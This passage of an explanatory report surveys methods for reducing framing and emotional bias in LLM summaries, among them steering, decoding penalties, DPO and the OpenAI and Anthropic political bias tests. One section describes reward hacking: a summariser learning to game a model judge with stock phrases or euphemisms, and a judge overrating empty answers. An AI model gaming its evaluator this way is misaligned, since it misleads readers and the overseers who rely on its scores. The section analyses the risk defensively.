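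More elaborate prompts also have mixed results. *REFER* tests a method that works out how common each opinion is before summarising. On one set of political tweets, the method reduced unfair representation by 16% for Llama 3 70B but increased it by 4% for Llama 3 8B. Harrison (2025) reports that, in Stanford research, prompts could move many models to a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. That research was about answers on political issues, not summaries, and users could also trust a summary that is too calm.

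### Summarising a text in thirds

To stop models from favouring the opening, Alessa and colleagues split each text into three equal parts, had the model summarise each part separately at about the same length, and joined the results. On reviews, these summaries resembled the whole source more closely than those from any other remedy. On news, however, all three models changed the sentiment more often with this method than without a remedy.

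One likely reason is that the model summarises each part without access to the others. Given only the last third of the fire story from the browser audit, it would describe a fire breaking out without indicating that the fire was over. Giving each third equal space also gives a town's budget history as much room as its lead readings, if the report divides that way.

### Making negative words less likely

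A language model writes by giving each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and then picking one. Developers can use a decoding method to change these probabilities before the model picks. Alessa and colleagues multiplied the probability of words on a negative list by 0.3 and doubled the probability of keywords from the middle of the source, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

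They describe this as the most effective remedy for framing because it cut the share of Llama 3 8B's review summaries with changed sentiment from 14.5% to 13.6%, or nine fewer summaries in 1,000. On news, this method and the other five decoding methods they tried made framing worse for all three models.

The difference between reviews and news may come from how the models changed framing without a remedy. Llama 3 8B's most common change was from positive to neutral in reviews and from negative to neutral in news interviews. Removing negative words might therefore offset the shift in reviews but strengthen the one in news.

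This method would suppress accurate alarm as well as exaggeration. Suppose a model is about to complete "Lead has … the water" and gives "contaminated" a probability of 60% and "entered" 40%. If only "contaminated" is on the list, its probability falls to

0.6 × 0.3 / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4) = 31%

That makes the sentence milder without changing much else. But suppose the model is completing "Tests show the water is …", with "unsafe" at 90% and "safe" at 10%. The same rule raises the probability of "safe" to

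0.1 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1) = 27%

The multiplier depends only on the word, so it is 0.3 whether the water is harmless or poisonous. This makes the model's wording calmer everywhere and can even turn a warning into a false statement.

### Steering the model's activations

As a model reads and writes, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, changed these numbers directly in 13 models while the models wrote summaries. For sentiment, they took 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in being positive or negative, recorded the activations at the end of each text, and averaged the differences:

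steering vector = average of (activations for the positive text − activations for the negative text)

During writing, they added this vector to the activations, multiplied by a chosen strength. A negative strength pushes the summary towards negative sentiment.

When a small Llama model summarized news articles without steering, the summaries had an average sentiment score of −0.08. Steering at strength 1 raised the score to 0.20 and at strength 2 to 0.79, while a prompt asking for an optimistic summary raised it to 0.27. In larger models, prompting worked about as well as steering and barely reduced summary quality.

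At steering strengths above about 2, the models began to invent facts that fitted the tone, such as good news that was not in the source. At even higher strengths, they repeated the same words over and over. Steering for sentiment caused more invented facts than steering for readability, and larger models were less affected. In a summary of the water report, an invented claim that the town had fixed its pipes would be much worse than the word "insist".

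Combining steering with a prompt gave the best balance. For one Gemma model, steering at strength 0.5 with a prompt changed sentiment about as much as steering at strength 1.5 without one. Braun and colleagues also tried switching the steering off whenever the text was already positive enough, which reduced the damage but weakened the effect. To preserve alarm that the facts justify, the switch would have to depend on how serious the source's facts are rather than on the tone of the summary so far.

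### Fine-tuning on human summaries

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the desired output. Pastorino and Moosavi found that models fine-tuned on the BBC's one-sentence news summaries produced framed summaries less often than their base versions did. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 7.8 to 19.3 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

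Shorter summaries could explain some of the reduction in framing after fine-tuning. A model trained on one-sentence summaries learns to write briefly, and the texts labelled as framed averaged 147 words, compared with 83 for the others. If about half the texts were framed, the weak correlation between length and framing (r = 0.19) implies that a text 100 words shorter is roughly 6 percentage points less likely to get the label. Length therefore probably can't explain the whole reduction, unless fine-tuning shortened the summaries by several hundred words.

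Fine-tuning may also have lowered framing rates by making some models' summaries vaguer, the same reason that weak models often score low. A fairer test would ask the base model for one sentence of the same length and compare only summaries that experts judge fluent and accurate.

Even a real reduction in framing might not improve a summary. "A report has examined a town's water" has no framing that a judge would notice, but it wouldn't tell residents what the report found.

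### Training for neutrality

NeuS (2022) trained models to write neutral summaries of American political news. Each training example paired a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing article about the same event with an expert's summary. One version learned to write a neutral title before the summary.

Polarity calibration, a 2024 method, is meant to preserve the source's polarity (how positive or negative it is), according to *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (Ri, Deas and McKeown, 2025). NeuS, by contrast, was designed to remove the leanings of the articles it combines.

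Later researchers mostly built on NeuS. *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes NeuS as the only dataset available for the task. The study gave the model a graph of how the events in the articles relate to one another, and scored the summaries on polarisation and arousal.

*Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints* adds two penalties to the usual training on expert summaries. One is

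|similarity to left-wing articles − similarity to right-wing articles|

which is zero when a summary is equally similar to both sides. The other pulls summaries towards the experts' writing and away from partisan articles. The resulting model, NeutraSum, had the lowest arousal score of the systems tested:

| Text | Arousal score |
|---|---|
| Source articles | 2.44 |
| NeuS (two versions) | 1.81 and 1.82 |
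| PEGASUS, with no neutrality training | 1.75 |
| NeutraSum | 1.72 |
| Expert summaries | 1.48 |

NeutraSum's neutrality penalties can account for very little of its reduction in emotional-word scores. PEGASUS, an ordinary summariser for sets of news articles, achieved about 96% of that reduction (0.69 of 0.72 points). The measure adds up the scores of emotional words, so shorter texts tend to score lower whatever their tone.

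The study also counts a lower score as better in every case. If one summary reports that a bomb killed 12 people and another mentions "an event at a market", the second will probably look more neutral.

### Learning from preferred summaries

A model can learn from comparisons between summaries instead of imitating one correct summary. Ri and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write nine summaries of one political side's views. A different model scored them for covering the main points and adding nothing unsupported, and the researchers kept the best. This worked better than prompts that had models debate or criticise their own drafts, which did little better than a plain request.

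They then trained the model on these choices using direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each pair of summaries, DPO minimises

loss = −log σ(β × (change for preferred − change for rejected))

Here "change" is the logarithm of how much more likely the model has become to write that summary since training began. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The loss falls as the preferred summary becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. This training improved the summaries further, especially in avoiding unsupported claims, but Ri and colleagues did not select summaries for tone.

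Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train five small models to summarise congressional speeches neutrally even when a prompt asked for a liberal or conservative slant (*Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models*). With these slanted prompts, the models' average neutrality score rose from 1.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, as rated by a model judge. Untuned models scored 4.2 with a neutral prompt. Qwen3.5-9B improved less than the average, reaching only 3.1.

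These are large gains, though no people checked the ratings. The test used steered summaries, so it doesn't show whether DPO would improve a default one. The training also has a drawback for anyone with a good reason to want a summary of one party's case, such as a student preparing for a debate.

### Which emotion should training penalise?

The same training method can teach a model to be accurate or merely calm, depending on which summary gets the better score. Suppose that specialists rate the seriousness of the water report at 3.0 out of 5, as in the earlier example, and that people rate the alarm in the plain summary at 2.5. A developer could penalise alarm itself, or penalise the gap between the alarm expressed and the alarm justified:

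penalty = |alarm expressed − alarm justified|

| Summary | Alarm expressed | Gap from seriousness of the source | Gap from seriousness of the facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Escalated | 4.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Flattened | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.3 |

If training penalizes the alarm a summary expresses, the flattened summary scores best, so the model would be rewarded for hiding the reading above the limit. If training instead penalizes the difference in alarm between the summary and its source, the plain summary scores best and the flattened one scores worst.

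If the developer calculates the last column by rating only the facts that the summary kept, the flattened summary again scores best, and a model could improve its score by leaving out frightening facts.

For drinking water, a developer might want to penalize missing alarm more heavily than excess alarm. But if each missing point counts three times as much as an excess point, the plain summary's penalty becomes 1.5, and the escalated one has a lower penalty of 1.2. Ratings of alarm aren't precise enough for half a point to matter that much. Ignoring the first half point of any gap would solve this, leaving penalties of 0 for the plain summary, 0.7 for the escalated one and 3.9 for the flattened one.

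Alarm is also only one part of framing, so the developer would still need separate penalties for loaded wording and omitted facts.

### How a model could exploit the judge

People can't rate every summary in a long training run, so a model judge would have to rate most of them. Specialists or a judge can use the source to rate how much alarm is justified before the summariser writes anything, so that rating is fairly safe from manipulation. The rating of expressed alarm is more vulnerable because it depends on the summariser's own words.

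If the judge gives too much weight to stock phrases, the summariser could write a dull account of the lead readings, add "This is a serious concern" at the end, and receive the ideal score of 3.0, even though most readers skim past the phrase. If training penalises all emotion, the summariser could replace "police killed a man" with "an incident involving police". Neither requires any intention to cheat, because training reinforces whatever wording happens to score well.

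Even picking the highest-scoring of several drafts favors those that the judge overrates. Suppose nine drafts vary in true quality and the judge's errors vary by the same amount. On average, the top-scoring draft will seem about 2.1 standard deviations of true quality better than a typical one, but only half of that advantage will be real. Training can make this worse, because the model can learn to produce the kinds of text that the judge overrates.

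Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes one such weakness. GPT-5, acting as a judge, sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but failed to do what the user had asked. A model rewarded by such a judge could learn to give pleasant, empty answers, though no one had trained a model to exploit this weakness.

The usual defence is to evaluate the finished model with people and with a judge not used in its training. Ri and colleagues, for example, chose drafts with one model and evaluated the results with other measures and human raters. If the training judge's scores keep improving while people's ratings stay the same, the summariser is probably just learning what that judge scores highly.

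### Keeping emotion on purpose

Developers can also aim for a tone other than neutral. Xiang, Neerincx and Tan (2026), in *Dialogue Summarization with Emotion Dynamics Using Topic- and Participant-Centric Decomposition*, tried to preserve the emotions in conversations. Their system labels the emotion of each remark, summarises the conversation once by topic and once by speaker, and combines the summaries.

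They tested the labels and an instruction to preserve emotional changes separately. The table shows how much of each speaker's sequence of emotions survived in Llama 3.1 8B's summaries, where 1 would be a perfect score:

| Setup | Work meetings | Two-person dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.377 | 0.382 |
| Instruction only | 0.437 | 0.353 |
| Emotion labels only | 0.365 | 0.470 |
| Both | 0.540 | 0.468 |

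For meetings, the big improvement came only when both were used. For the two-person dialogues, which were more emotional, the labels accounted for all of the improvement. The loss of content was modest. A score for how much the summary helps another model fill in missing words from the conversation fell from 0.072 to 0.065 for meetings and from 0.089 to 0.081 for dialogues.

The overlap score doesn't penalise a summary for adding emotions that nobody expressed, so a model could raise it by naming more emotions. A measure that does penalise such additions also rose for meetings, from 0.148 to 0.250, which suggests that the gain is at least partly real. However, the meetings had no human emotion labels. One model predicted the speakers' emotions, and Llama 3.1 8B both wrote the summaries and identified the emotions in them.

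This is good evidence that a summariser can keep emotion when someone asks it to and tells it where the emotion is. But it keeps exaggerated panic as faithfully as justified fear. To preserve only accurate alarm in news, a developer could replace the emotion labels with ratings of how serious each fact is.

### What the developers' own tests measure

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each question that range from a charged liberal wording to a charged conservative one. GPT-5 thinking then scores the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults:

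- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another without a reason
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Bias was more common after emotionally charged questions, especially liberal ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias. Most real questions aren't political, so this estimate is weak evidence of how often political answers are biased.

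Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested models with 1,350 pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposite sides, such as asking for an essay in favour of each party's health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether both answers had similar depth and quality, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused. On even-handedness, the main measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. As judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the even-handedness judgments, while people in a similar exercise agreed on 85%.

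Anthropic also trains Claude to be even-handed by rewarding answers that fit traits such as discussing politics without being identifiable as liberal or conservative. Anthropic has reported a political bias assessment for each new model since Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025.

Neither evaluation measures how a summary changes its source. OpenAI's uses questions and excludes answers that depend on web search, where a model often summarises articles. The task types Anthropic names include essays, stories, analysis and jokes, but not summaries. Some of the measures would still be useful for summaries. One-sided coverage is a form of selective emphasis. A developer could also give a model two articles that argue opposite sides and check whether it softens one more than the other.

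Both approaches address emotional tone only indirectly. OpenAI penalises charged language that amplifies the user's slant, which is a different problem from a summary sounding more alarming than its source. Anthropic's even-handedness score compares two answers with each other, so a model that described dangers too calmly in both answers could still score well.

### A test that counts both errors

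To find out whether a remedy removes exaggeration without losing accurate alarm, a developer could do the following:

1. Collect articles on many topics, with plenty of serious stories and plenty of ordinary ones that sound alarming. Keep some topics entirely out of training.
2. Have specialists rate how alarming each article's bare facts are, before anyone sees a summary.
3. Summarise each article with the original model, with a simple warning prompt and with the new remedy, at the same length.
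4. Have people rate the alarm in each summary without knowing which system wrote it. Use a model judge only if it played no part in training.
5. Report false alarms, missed alarms, omitted facts and factual errors separately for each topic.

Testing on unseen topics matters because a model can learn shortcuts. If most of the alarming immigration stories in its training data were exaggerated, it may learn to describe immigration calmly, whatever the facts. It would then do well on new immigration stories without having learned to judge how serious a story is. Stories about contaminated food or failing dams would be a better test of that.

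The test also needs enough serious articles. Detecting a rise in missed alarms from 20% to 30% with 80% power takes about 290 serious articles per system, or fewer if all the systems summarise the same ones. If one article in five were serious, a random sample would need about 1,450 articles, so it makes sense to include extra serious ones.

The remedy passes if false alarms fall while missed alarms, omissions and factual errors don't rise by more than a margin set in advance. It should also outperform the warning prompt, since there is little point in retraining a model if a one-sentence prompt works as well.

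None of the studies above ran a test like this. *When Bigger Isn't Better* took a step towards it by measuring several kinds of fairness at once, but its neutrality score is the share of sentences with neutral sentiment, so a justified warning lowers it as much as an exaggerated one.
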